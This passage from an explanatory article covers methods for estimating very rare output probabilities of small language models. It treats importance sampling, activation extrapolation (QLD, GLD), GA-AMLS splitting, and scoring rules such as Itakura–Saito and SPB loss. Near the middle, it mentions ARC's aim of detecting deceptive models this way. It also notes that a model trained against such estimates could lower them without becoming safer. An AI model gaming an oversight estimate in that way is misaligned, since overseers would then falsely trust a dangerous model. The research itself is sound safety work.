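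Unlike ordinary red-teaming, these methods aim to cover the possible bad inputs broadly, which Hilton contrasts with a specific adversary who finds bad inputs in a particular way. Wu notes that models trained against one kind of search generally gain little protection against others. Training against a sampler that covered many kinds of triggering input might therefore leave fewer gaps in protection, but the sampler would still have to find an example of each kind.

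## Estimators that work from activations

The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when no search could find an input that produces it. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen result. Importance sampling would therefore return zero for a particular hash, but treating the bits as coin flips gives an estimate of 2^-256, or about 10^-77, without needing an example.

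Wu and Hilton try something similar for language models in their other two estimators, and call it activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations (the values it computes internally), and estimate the rare probability from the distribution's tail. They use the 512 activations at the last position in the text, just before the final matrix turns them into logits (the unembedding step). The next token depends on the input only through these numbers.

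Because the inputs are ordinary, a single sample can be used for every target, whereas ITGIS and MHIS have to search again for each new one. The activation-based estimators also never use the probability of an input, so, as ARC points out, they would work unchanged on inputs whose tokens depend on one another.

### A normal curve for the logit deficit

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two and serves as a baseline. For each input x it records how far the target's logit falls short of the largest logit:

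Δ(x) = M_t(x) − max_i M_i(x).

If "tree" has a logit of 9 and the largest logit is 14, Δ is −5. When the model outputs "tree", Δ is zero. GLD computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of Δ over the sample and treats Δ as normally distributed. Its estimate is the area under the normal curve at or above zero, which equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is −12 and σ is 2, zero lies six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about one in a billion.

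With a sample of 65,536 inputs, sampling noise in μ and σ would change this estimate by only about 10%. The assumption that the curve is normal matters far more, because the estimate concerns values six standard deviations from the mean and almost the whole sample lies within four. A Student-t distribution is a bell curve with thicker tails, whose thickness depends on a number called the degrees of freedom (fewer means thicker). With five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability of exceeding six standard deviations is about 1 in 3,500 instead of one in a billion. The normal curve also cannot be exactly right, since it gives some probability to values above zero, and Δ is never above zero.

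In practice, Wu and Hilton replace Φ(μ/σ) with a formula of similar shape,

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and fit the four parameters a, b, c and ε to the reference probabilities of the targets for each input distribution. With a = 1/√2, b = −2.7 and the other two at zero, the formula stays within about 25% of the normal tail over the benchmark's whole range. The fit is free to choose other values, though. A smaller a thickens the tail, and c sets a floor under every estimate.

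The reference probabilities thus provide the shape of the tail, which the sample cannot. GLD itself contributes little more than a ranking of the targets by μ/σ, from likely to unlikely. Without known probabilities for similar outputs, a user would have to go back to the plain normal curve.

### The presumption of independence

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the more ambitious method, makes a different assumption about the tail. It comes from a line of research at ARC that began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this presumption as treating two random variables as independent until someone gives an argument to the contrary. Christiano and colleagues say the principle is common in informal mathematical arguments, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating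 it in essentially this form in 2012.

Wu illustrates it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(log N)² twin pairs up to N, or 21 pairs up to 1,000. The true number is 35, so the estimate is fairly good for so little work. Further arguments can refine it. For example, every prime x except 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime than an arbitrary number.

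Sudoku shows how badly the same reasoning can fail. A completed grid must satisfy 27 rules, one for each row, column and box. There are 9^81 ways to fill the grid with digits, and treating the 27 rules as independent gives an estimate of 3×10^-5 valid grids. The true number is about 7×10^21. Wu improves the estimate to about 15,000 by considering only grids whose nine boxes are already correct and treating the row and column rules as independent. This is still too low by a factor of more than 10^17.

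The presumption is therefore only a starting point, and its accuracy depends on accounting for the important dependencies. QLD accounts only for linear correlation. Wu describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid of sampling and deductive estimation, his term for reasoning from an object's structure. In QLD, the activations come from sampling, and the deductive part calculates exactly which combinations of them would produce the target.

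### QLD: splitting and recombining

QLD splits each final activation into two parts and applies the presumption of independence to them. For a target token t, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on n = 2^16 random inputs and record the final activation v for each.
2. Whiten the activations. Subtract their mean μ and change coordinates to u = A^-1(v − μ), where the matrix A satisfies AAᵀ = Σ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The new coordinates have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with one another.
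3. Find the shortest vector in whitened space that would make the model output t, and call its direction d.
4. Split each activation into a + b, where a is the part along d and b is everything at right angles to d.
5. Combine every a with every b. This gives n², or 2^32, synthetic activations.
6. Return the share of them for which t has the largest logit:

P ≈ (1/n²) · #{(i, j) : a_i + b_j makes the model output t}.

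Whitening makes activations vary equally in all directions, so the perpendicular parts from the split in step 4 are uncorrelated. The length of a whitened vector also measures how unusual the activation is. If whitened activations were normally distributed, their density would fall with length, and the shortest vector that produces t would be the most likely of those that do.

Finding that vector is a standard kind of optimisation problem. The target must beat 48,261 other tokens, and each of these rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The region that survives all the cuts is convex, and the algorithm has to find its closest point to the origin. (Parulekar and Liu later found and corrected an error in the public code for this step.)

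QLD counts the successful combinations without checking all 4.3 billion one at a time. For a fixed b, the gap between the target's logit and each competitor's changes at a constant rate as a varies along the direction d, so each competitor sets an upper or lower limit on a. Together these limits define a single interval, which may be empty. QLD sorts the n values of a once, then computes the interval for each b and locates its two ends in the sorted list by binary search, which takes about 16 steps per end. The number of values between the ends is the number of successful partners for that b. The work grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n².

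A simplified case shows how much recombining can help. Suppose the target appears when the sum of two independent normal contributions with equal variance is at least six standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. In a sample of 65,536, the largest value of a normal variable is typically about 4.25 standard deviations above the mean, so even the largest observed sum usually falls well short of six. But QLD can pair the largest value of one contribution with the largest value of the other. Together they are about 8.5 single-contribution standard deviations above the mean, and because the standard deviation of the sum is √2 times that of one contribution, this pair reaches about six standard deviations of the sum.

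### When recombining works

According to Wu and Hilton, QLD performs well only if the parts a and b are independent and have roughly equal influence on whether the target appears.

Whitening guarantees that the parts are uncorrelated, but not that they are independent. Suppose that the model outputs the target exactly when two parts, a and b, are both +1. Suppose also that each part is +1 on one input in a thousand, −1 on another one in a thousand, and zero on the rest, and that the two are never nonzero on the same input. Then a and b are uncorrelated and the target never appears, but QLD would combine a +1 from one input with a +1 from another and estimate a probability of one in a million.

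Dependence can also make the estimate too low. If both parts are nonzero on the same one in a thousand inputs, with their signs chosen independently, they are again uncorrelated, but the target now appears once in 4,000 inputs. Each part equals +1 once in 2,000 inputs, so QLD would estimate one in four million, which is a thousand times too low. In the benchmark, however, most of QLD's errors are overestimates.

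Real activations have at least one dependence that follows from the model's design. Just before the unembedding, a step called LayerNorm rescales every activation to a standard size, so an unusually large a must come with a somewhat smaller remainder. QLD's synthetic activations don't preserve this dependence, so they generally have the wrong size. Because the total is spread over 512 coordinates, the effect is probably small unless a is extreme, but extreme values determine the estimate.

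The second condition determines how many samples QLD needs. Wu and Hilton consider a target with probability 10^-9 in three cases:

| How a and b share the influence | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Equally | about 3×10^4 |
| In a ratio of 1:2 | about 10^5 |
| One part has all of it | about 10^9 |

If the two parts influence the output equally, n samples give n² useful combinations, and the expected number of successes, n²p, reaches one when n = 1/√p, or about 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If one part has all the influence, recombining gains nothing, because a value of that part that succeeds will do so with every value of the other part, but it must first appear in the original sample, as in naive sampling.

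The 1:2 figure follows if both contributions are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The largest of n normal values is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, so the best pair sums to about 3√(2 ln n) above average. The sum has standard deviation √(1² + 2²) = √5, so an event of probability p lies about √5·√(2 ln(1/p)) above average. The best pair reaches this value when n = p^(−5/9), which is 10^5 for p = 10^-9. QLD's 65,536 samples are therefore enough for an equal split across the whole benchmark, but slightly too few for a 1:2 split at the rarest targets.

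It isn't obvious that the direction d splits the influence even roughly equally between a and b. If the target had only one serious competitor, the boundary of the region that produces t would be flat, and the shortest vector to it would be perpendicular to it. Changing b would then never bring an activation closer to the boundary, so only a would affect the outcome and QLD would do no better than counting. The method depends on the target having several competitors whose logits vary with b. Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying a variety of others, so the case for it is mainly empirical.

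They also found that QLD's performance levels off as the number of samples grows. This suggests that the independence assumption limits QLD in practice, since more samples would keep improving the estimates if the problem were an uneven split. With unlimited samples, QLD converges on the probability that the target would have if a and b were independent, which is wrong if they are dependent.

### GA-AMLS: climbing through activation space

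Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), also starts from 65,536 ordinary activations. It fits a smooth distribution to them instead of recombining them, then moves into the tail in stages. It does this with Webb and colleagues' splitting method, applied to activations instead of inputs. An activation is a list of real numbers, so unlike a word, it can change by a small amount.

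GA-AMLS takes activations from just before LayerNorm, so that altered activations don't need to have a standard size, and whitens them. A few of the raw coordinates vary by orders of magnitude more than the rest, so without whitening, a step of the same length would be very large for some coordinates and negligible for others. GA-AMLS then models the whitened coordinates as independent, each with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and uses this fitted distribution in place of the input distribution for the rest of the calculation.

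GA-AMLS scores a whitened activation u by the target's margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. To get the logits, it undoes the whitening, then applies LayerNorm and the unembedding. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero.

The climb begins with 2,000 activations from the sample, called particles. GA-AMLS sets a threshold at the 60th percentile of their margins, so that about 40% of them, or 800, survive. It draws from the survivors, with repeats, until it has 2,000 again. The copies are identical at first, so each particle then makes 900 small random moves, and GA-AMLS rejects any move that would take it below the threshold. The refreshed particles have higher margins than before, and the next threshold is the 60th percentile of these. The process stops when the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the survival fractions,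 because

Pr(margin ≥ 0) = Pr(margin ≥ L₁) · Pr(margin ≥ L₂ given margin ≥ L₁) · … ,

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds and the last of them is zero.

If 40% of the particles survive at each level, K levels correspond to a probability of 0.4^K. Reaching 10^-9 takes 9/0.398 = 22.6, so about 23 levels, and reaching 10^-5 takes 13. The thresholds adapt to the particles, so nobody has to guess in advance how rare the target is. In the ideal case of independent particles, the relative error of the product is about √(K(1 − 0.4)/(0.4 × 2,000)), which is 13% for a target at 10^-9. Naive sampling would need about 60 billion inputs to match that error. Splitting needs about 41 million moves for one such target, but none of them requires running the whole model.

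Each move has a deterministic part and a random part:

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where π is the density of the fitted distribution, h is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient ∇log π points towards more typical activations, so it pulls particles back towards the centre of the distribution. It contains no information about the target. The rising thresholds do all the work of pushing the particles towards activations that produce it. An acceptance rule like that of MHIS keeps the particles distributed according to π above the threshold. GA-AMLS adjusts h during the first 126 moves of each level until it accepts about 57% of proposals, and then holds it fixed.

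Parulekar and Liu chose these settings using tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, the range that Wu and Hilton had used to tune the search methods. Random moves without the gradient typically about doubled the loss, even with twice as many moves. Replacing the Student-t distribution with a normal one typically raised the loss fivefold.

With exact sampling, splitting is unbiased for the distribution it samples from. Leaving aside whether the activations are realistic, GA-AMLS can therefore go wrong in two main ways. The particles may not move enough between levels, or the fitted distribution may be wrong. Parulekar and Liu checked the movement and found that acceptance rates stayed near the intended 57%, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. In the runs they examined, a particle's margin lost most of its connection to earlier values within about 9 to 13 of the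 900 available moves. Neither check is conclusive, since particles can move freely within one region and never reach another, but both suggest that the fitted distribution is the bigger problem.

The paper's abstract presents GA-AMLS as a replacement for the independence assumptions of earlier methods, but a footnote acknowledges that the method makes an independence assumption of its own. In one respect, this assumption is stronger than QLD's. QLD splits each activation once and keeps the remaining 511 dimensions as the model produced them, including any dependence among them, whereas GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent, with distributions of the same shape. Parulekar and Liu argue that the advantage of GA-AMLS is that its assumption is explicit and researchers can replace it with a better one. QLD, by contrast, can never use a value of *a* more extreme than those in its sample.

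The whitened coordinates are also partly arbitrary, because many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ and the whitened spaces they give differ by a rotation. The choice of A doesn't affect QLD, since a rotation preserves lengths and right angles. But a product of separate Student-t distributions changes when the axes rotate, so GA-AMLS could give different estimates for two equally valid ways of whitening the same activations.

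### How thick the tails should be

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the thickness of the tails matters by varying the degrees of freedom. For 12 targets from each of three input distributions (hex, colon and english) on the two-layer model, they counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. The effect was large for hex. The table adds the standard deviation of each coordinate, calculated from the formula for a Student-t distribution with a scale of one.

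| Degrees of freedom | Standard deviation at scale one | Hex estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 0% |
| 5 (the default) | 1.29 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 50% |
| Infinite (normal distribution) | 1.00 | 92% |

For hex, then, a normal distribution almost always puts far too little probability in the region that produces the target. The change made little difference for colon and english, so the problem is specific to certain inputs. Each percentage comes from 12 targets with one run each, so the 8% at the default setting is a single target. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0% and 8%, but the difference between 0% and 92% is far too large for that.

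The test may combine the effect of thicker tails with the effect of a wider distribution. In the pseudocode, every coordinate has a scale of one whatever the degrees of freedom, so thickening the tails also widens the whole distribution. The default distribution is 29% wider than the whitened activations, which have a standard deviation of one. Extra width alone can greatly raise a tail probability. For a normal variable, widening the curve by 29% raises the probability of an event six standard deviations above the mean from one in a billion to about 1.7 in a million. If the test used the same scale throughout, some of the improvement on hex may come from width instead of tail shape. Repeating the test with every distribution rescaled to a standard deviation of one would separate the two effects.

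The count also includes only underestimates, so a distribution with very thick tails could score 0% because all its estimates were too high. Parulekar and Liu accordingly describe five degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise, even though three did better on this test.

In a second comparison, they kept five degrees of freedom but scaled all 512 coordinates by a single random factor, so that extreme values tend to occur together. The share of severe underestimates on hex fell from 8% to 0%, and they conclude that treating the coordinates as independent is a real limitation. This is plausible, since nothing about a neural network would make its whitened activations independent, but the evidence here is an improvement on one target out of 12.

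### Activations that no input produces

All three methods describe activations without identifying which inputs would produce them. The possible inputs, however many, produce only a finite set of activations in a 512-dimensional space, so an extreme point that GA-AMLS reaches may lie far from all of them. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation that their method shares with QLD. Fitting the distribution to real activations keeps the particles in a roughly realistic region, but this works least well in the far tail, where the fit has almost no data.

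Suppose that no input from D makes the model output "tree". The true probability is then zero, and importance sampling would return zero. But a Student-t distribution gives some probability to every region of activation space, including the region where "tree" has the largest logit. GA-AMLS would therefore reach that region and report a positive number. Its output would not distinguish this case from a real but very rare behaviour. By contrast, a developer can run and inspect any triggering input that a search method finds.

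The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates to tell a deceptive model from a benign one, which requires the benign model's estimate to be far lower. If activations that no input produces keep both estimates above some minimum, that gap could disappear. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating their estimates as diagnostic evidence and combining them with checks on actual inputs.

The same problem affects ARC's hope of training a model to lower its estimated probability of a catastrophe. The model could lower the estimate by changing only how it responds to activations that no input produces, which would leave its behaviour just as dangerous.

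## How the estimates are scored

To compare methods, researchers need a rule that turns a few hundred estimates into one number. The most familiar rule, squared error, fails when the true values run from 10^-9 to 10^-5. Let p be a target's reference probability and q the estimate, so that squared error is (p − q)². If p is 10^-5 and q is twice as large, the squared error is 10^-10. If p is 10^-9 and q is ten thousand times as large, the squared error is almost the same, and if q is zero, it is only 10^-18. The average would depend almost entirely on the most common targets, and a method could return zero for all the rare ones without noticeably worsening its score.

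Dividing the squared error by p² makes all targets count equally, but an estimate of zero then always has an error of 1, while a tenfold overestimate has an error of 81. A method that always returned zero would therefore score better than one that was usually ten times too high.

### Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito proposed in the 1960s for comparing a spectrum with an approximation of it. It is zero when q equals p and depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error costs the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. For a tenfold underestimate, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For a tenfold overestimate, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40.

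The table gives the penalty for other errors, calculated from the formulas. It also includes two scores explained below: log-space squared error, (ln p − ln q)², and a version of the loss that Parulekar and Liu introduced.

| Error | Itakura–Saito | Log-space squared error | SPB loss (α = 1.5, no shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times too low | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 2 times too high | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
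| 10 times too low | 6.70 | 5.30 | 2.96 |
| 10 times too high | 1.40 | 5.30 | 2.96 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 47.7 | 59.3 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 47.7 | 59.3 |

Under Itakura–Saito loss, the penalty for a large underestimate grows in proportion to the error, while the penalty for an overestimate grows only with the error's logarithm. This suits a safety audit, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But the reasons Wu and Hilton give for choosing this loss are that it is sensitive to ratios and is a proper scoring rule.

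### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011).

Itakura–Saito loss can be derived from a rule of this kind. Suppose someone reports a probability q for an event, and receives a penalty of ln q + 1/q if it happens and ln q if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is p, the average penalty is ln q + p/q. This is lowest at q = p, where it equals ln p + 1. Reporting q instead of p therefore raises the average penalty by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is the Itakura–Saito loss.

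Log-space squared error isn't proper. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that a model produces "tree" on one input in 100,000 or on one in a billion. The probability that the next input produces "tree" is the average of the two rates, about 5×10^-6. This is also the best answer under Itakura–Saito loss, with an expected loss of 3.9, compared with 49 for an answer of 10^-7. Under log-space squared error, the best answer is instead the geometric mean of the two rates, 10^-7, which has an expected loss of 21.2, compared with 36.5 for 5×10^-6. A forecaster who wanted a good score would therefore report a probability fifty times too low.

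Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out which scores avoid this. Under mild conditions, reporting the mean is always optimal only if the score has the form

φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q)

for some convex function φ. This is a Bregman divergence, the gap at p between the curve φ and the straight line that touches it at q. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error, and φ(t) = −ln t gives Itakura–Saito loss. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), financial econometricians regularly use the score from −ln t to evaluate forecasts of variance.

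Using the wrong score can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew how the data were generated and reported the true mean each day, while another reported 0.05 every day. The forecaster who always reported 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and an average percentage error about one-eighteenth as large.

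Whether a score is proper matters less on this benchmark than in that simulation, because each estimate is compared with a nearly known probability, and log-space squared error, like Itakura–Saito loss, is zero when the two agree. Wu and Hilton report both scores and describe the results as qualitatively identical. A proper score also does not necessarily favour an unbiased estimator. Naive sampling is unbiased, but its Itakura–Saito loss is infinite because most of its estimates are zero.

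### The fitted correction

The search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, also return zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every method's estimates before scoring them, replacing each raw estimate x with

ax^c + b.

On logarithmic axes, the ax^c part of the formula ax^c + b is a straight line. Multiplying by a corrects estimates that are all too high or too low by the same factor, and the power c corrects estimates that are too spread out or too bunched together. Adding b turns zeros into a small positive number and hardly changes larger estimates. The fit for Gaussian Logit Difference uses its own four-parameter formula instead.

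Wu and Hilton chose a, b and c to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss, fitting them separately for each method and input distribution. They used leave-one-out cross-validation so that no target was scored with a fit that had included it. With 256 targets, this means fitting the three numbers to 255 of them, scoring the corrected estimate for the remaining one, and repeating this until each target has been left out once. For log-space squared error, they refitted the numbers to minimise that loss.

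The correction removes some errors completely. An estimator that is always a thousand times too low would get a perfect score with a = 1,000, and so would one that always returns p², with c = 0.5. The fitted score therefore measures how well the estimates predict the reference probabilities after recalibration, and is only weak evidence of whether the raw estimates are right.

Leave-one-out validation guards against overfitting, but the correction still depends on the reference probabilities of the other 255 targets. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these in deployment. Any benchmark needs known answers to score estimates, but this one also uses them to adjust the estimates. A developer could perhaps fit the correction to outputs common enough to measure by sampling and apply it to rarer ones, but the benchmark doesn't test whether this works.

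### The score of a constant guess

The correction also limits how bad a score can be. If the estimates contain no information, the best fit ignores them and returns the same number for every target. Wu and Hilton use the best constant guess as a baseline. They treat it as the performance of naive sampling, because the correction would turn all of that method's zero estimates into b.

The baseline can be worked out from the formulas. For a constant guess g, the average Itakura–Saito loss over the targets is

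E[p]/g − E[ln p] + ln g − 1,

where E is the average over targets. This is lowest when g equals the mean of the reference probabilities, E[p], and the loss is then ln E[p] − E[ln p], the logarithm of the arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the arithmetic mean is (10^-5 − 10^-9)/ln(10^4), or 1.09×10^-6. The geometric mean is 10^-7. The ratio is 10.9 and the loss is 2.38.

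For log-space squared error, the best constant estimate is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and its loss is the variance of ln p. If ln p is spread evenly over a width of ln(10^4) = 9.21, that variance is 9.21²/12 = 7.07. The baselines Wu and Hilton measured are close to both figures.

| | Itakura–Saito | Log-space squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread (calculated) | 2.38 | 7.07 |
| One-layer model | 2.49 | 6.47 |
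| Two-layer model | 2.59 | 6.87 |
| Four-layer model | 2.62 | 6.98 |

The measured Itakura–Saito baselines are probably a little higher because the benchmark has more targets towards the rare end, which lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean.

A fitted score should therefore lie roughly between zero for perfect estimates and 2.6 for useless ones. Of the 96 scores Wu and Hilton report for their four methods on 24 combinations of model and distribution, only two are worse than the constant's, both by less than 0.05. The raw estimates may have been worse than a constant more often, since the fit would have hidden most of the difference.

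### A loss that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates, zeros included. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss starts from

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral moves from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth, with more weight on distances near zero. (Parulekar and Liu use the letters p and q the other way round.) The score for a set of targets is the average of

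p^(α − 2 − γ) · B(p, q).

The parameter α determines how the costs of underestimates and overestimates compare. With ε and γ at zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error divided by p², and α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, errors in the two directions cost the same, and larger values make underestimates more expensive. The formula for α = 1.5 becomes simple once the integral is worked out:

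2√(q/p) + 2√(p/q) − 4.

An estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m has a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), which is 2.96 for a tenfold error.

The shift ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. It also causes slight deviations from the rule that equal ratios get the same loss, so Parulekar and Liu keep ε small. For α = 1.5 they use 3.5×10^-12, which matches their formula for keeping the deviation below 5% for errors of up to a factor of ten.

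The rarity weight γ is optional. At γ = 0, a given relative error counts about the same for every target. At γ = 1, it counts ten times as much for a target that is ten times rarer, so a target at 10^-9 has 10,000 times the weight of one at 10^-5. The rarest targets then have the most influence on the score, although their reference probabilities are the least reliable.

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for comparing methods, α between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products, and α between 3 and 6, with γ between 1 and 2, for audits of catastrophic risk. For any α above 2, the penalty for an overestimate has an upper limit, which at α = 4 is 1/6 before the shift and rarity weight are applied. A twofold underestimate then has a penalty of 0.83, five times the penalty for estimating a probability of 1. An estimator that always returned a probability of 1 would therefore score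 well in a catastrophic-risk audit, even though it provides no information.

The factor in front of B(p, q) also affects whether the score is proper. Parulekar and Liu argue that the factor gives no incentive to misreport, because it doesn't depend on the estimate and the total is still lowest when every estimate equals its reference probability. The total for log-space squared error is also lowest there. But when p is uncertain, the best estimate is a weighted mean, E[wp]/E[w], where w is the factor p^(α − 2 − γ) and E now averages over the possible values of p. At α = 2 and γ = 0, w is 1 and the best estimate is the ordinary mean. At α = 1.5, with γ still 0, w is 1/√p, and in the example with equally likely rates of 10^-5 and 10^-9, the best estimate is 10^-7. This underestimate also minimises the expected log-space squared error. Gneiting warns that weighting a score changes its optimal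 estimate "in peculiar ways".

### What a zero costs

At α = 1.5 and γ = 0, setting q to zero in the shifted formula gives a loss of about

2√(p/ε) − 4.

This is almost exactly the loss for an estimate equal to ε. The score therefore treats a zero as an estimate of about 3.5×10^-12, however rare the target is. The table shows the losses for a zero, again calculated from the formula, alongside those for α = 2. For α = 2, Parulekar and Liu use a shift of 3.3×10^-13, and the loss for a zero is p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε).

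| Reference probability | Cost of a zero, α = 1.5 | Cost of a zero, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10^-8 | 103 | 30,000 |
| 10^-7 | 334 | 300,000 |
| 10^-6 | 1,065 | 3 million |
| 10^-5 | 3,377 | 30 million |

Zeros on the less rare targets therefore count most. One zero on a target with probability 10^-6 counts as much as about 35 zeros on targets with probability 10^-9. This is partly reasonable, since missing a more common output is a bigger mistake. But ITGIS and MHIS return zeros most often for the rarest targets, so a few misses on more common ones can dominate their scores. A single zero at 10^-5 adds 13 to the average over 256 targets when α = 1.5, and more than 100,000 when α = 2.

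The size of the penalty also depends heavily on ε, which Parulekar and Liu chose to limit a distortion in how other errors are scored. At α = 1.5, making ε a hundred times larger would make the penalty for an estimate of zero about ten times smaller for all but the rarest targets. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the search methods fell steeply as ε increased, but their main comparisons between the activation-based methods hardly changed.

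The fitted correction is much more lenient. An estimator might be exactly right for every target above 10^-7 and return zero for every target below it. A zero is then useful evidence that a target is rare. With the targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the correction would replace the zeros with about 2×10^-8, a good guess for those targets, and the Itakura–Saito loss would be about 0.4, far better than the constant's 2.38. Without the correction, a zero is scored as an estimate that the target almost never occurs, and the same estimates would have an SPB loss of about 64 at α = 1.5.

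A constant guess would have a lower average SPB loss than any method Parulekar and Liu report, at both α = 1.5 and α = 2. At α = 1.5, guessing 10^-7 for every target would give an average loss of about 4.6 if the targets were evenly spread. The average could not exceed 16.2 however they were spread, because no guess would be off by more than a factor of 100. The lowest average reported for any method on any of the three models is 17.3. At α = 2, a constant guess of 1.09×10^-6 could not average more than 6.0, and the lowest reported average is 7.9.

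This comparison favors the constant, because choosing it requires knowing that all the targets lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5, even though it gives every target the same estimate. After Wu and Hilton fitted the correction, most of their methods beat the constant. Their estimates therefore contain information about which outputs are rarer, but the uncorrected estimates include errors so large that a fixed guess in the middle of the range would have scored better on average.

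## Which methods came out ahead

In the 2024 tests, the two methods that search for triggering inputs, ITGIS and MHIS, beat the two that extrapolate from activations. In the 2026 tests, which used uncorrected estimates and a new score, both search methods ranked lowest. Either GA-AMLS or QLD ranked first, depending on how heavily the score penalised underestimates.

### The 2024 ranking

The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton measured over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction. Lower is better.

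| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat QLD on every model, and QLD beat GLD. GLD improved on the constant by only about 5%, although its formula has four parameters fitted to known probabilities. The best method on each model cut the loss by less than half compared with the constant (45% on the one-layer model, 36% on the two-layer model and 44% on the four-layer model).

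The log-space scores are easier to interpret because the square root of the average squared error converts into a typical error factor. On the four-layer model, the constant guess was typically wrong by a factor of 14, QLD by 9, ITGIS by 7.5 and MHIS by 5. For an output with a probability of 10^-7, a typical MHIS estimate would be between 2×10^-8 and 5×10^-7. MHIS is a real improvement on the constant guess, but these errors were measured after the correction.

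The same figures measure how well each method predicts which outputs are rarer. In the four-layer model, MHIS accounts for about 63% of the variation in the logarithm of the reference probabilities, ITGIS for about 42% and QLD for about 31%.

### Depth

ITGIS had the lowest loss on the one-layer model, ITGIS and MHIS were almost level on the two-layer model, and MHIS was clearly ahead on the four-layer model. MHIS's lead grew because ITGIS got steadily worse with depth, while MHIS's loss hardly changed.

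ARC attributes this to the linear, token-by-token scores that ITGIS uses. Larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and are more likely to respond to combinations of tokens, which MHIS can account for.

Three models are thin evidence for a trend, but Parulekar and Liu found the same pattern when they reran both methods with the 2024 temperatures. They used SPB loss at α = 1.5, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. As the models got deeper, the loss rose from 225 to 443 to 707 for ITGIS, while for MHIS it fell from 456 to 453 to 380. Because this crossover appears in two papers that score the estimates so differently, it is probably the most dependable result in either ranking.

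QLD's trend is less clear. Its loss rose with depth in the 2024 results, from 1.70 to 2.16, but its SPB loss fell with depth in the 2026 results, from 67 to 47. Both trends could be real if QLD's estimates are less inflated on deeper models but also less informative about which targets are rarer, since the uncorrected score would then improve while the corrected one got worse. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in QLD's code, which may explain part of the difference.

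### Differences between input distributions

The averages hide large differences between the eight kinds of input. On the icl inputs, which repeat a pattern for the model to continue, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model, while ITGIS had a loss of 2.30, not far below that of a constant guess. On the spanish inputs, ITGIS did better than MHIS.

The icl result fits ARC's explanation. To continue a pattern, a model has to relate tokens to one another, and ITGIS can't represent those relations because it scores each position separately. The 2026 results suggest that this is a problem only in the deepest model. ITGIS's SPB loss on icl was 38 on the one-layer model, 26 on the two-layer model, where it beat every other method, and 940 on the four-layer model. The spanish result is harder to explain. Perhaps the Spanish fragments affect the output more or less separately, as ITGIS assumes,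 while MHIS works poorly because it replaces one token at a time and there are so many possible words. Nobody has tested this. The difference did recur in 2026, when ITGIS had a loss of 312 on spanish and MHIS had 744.

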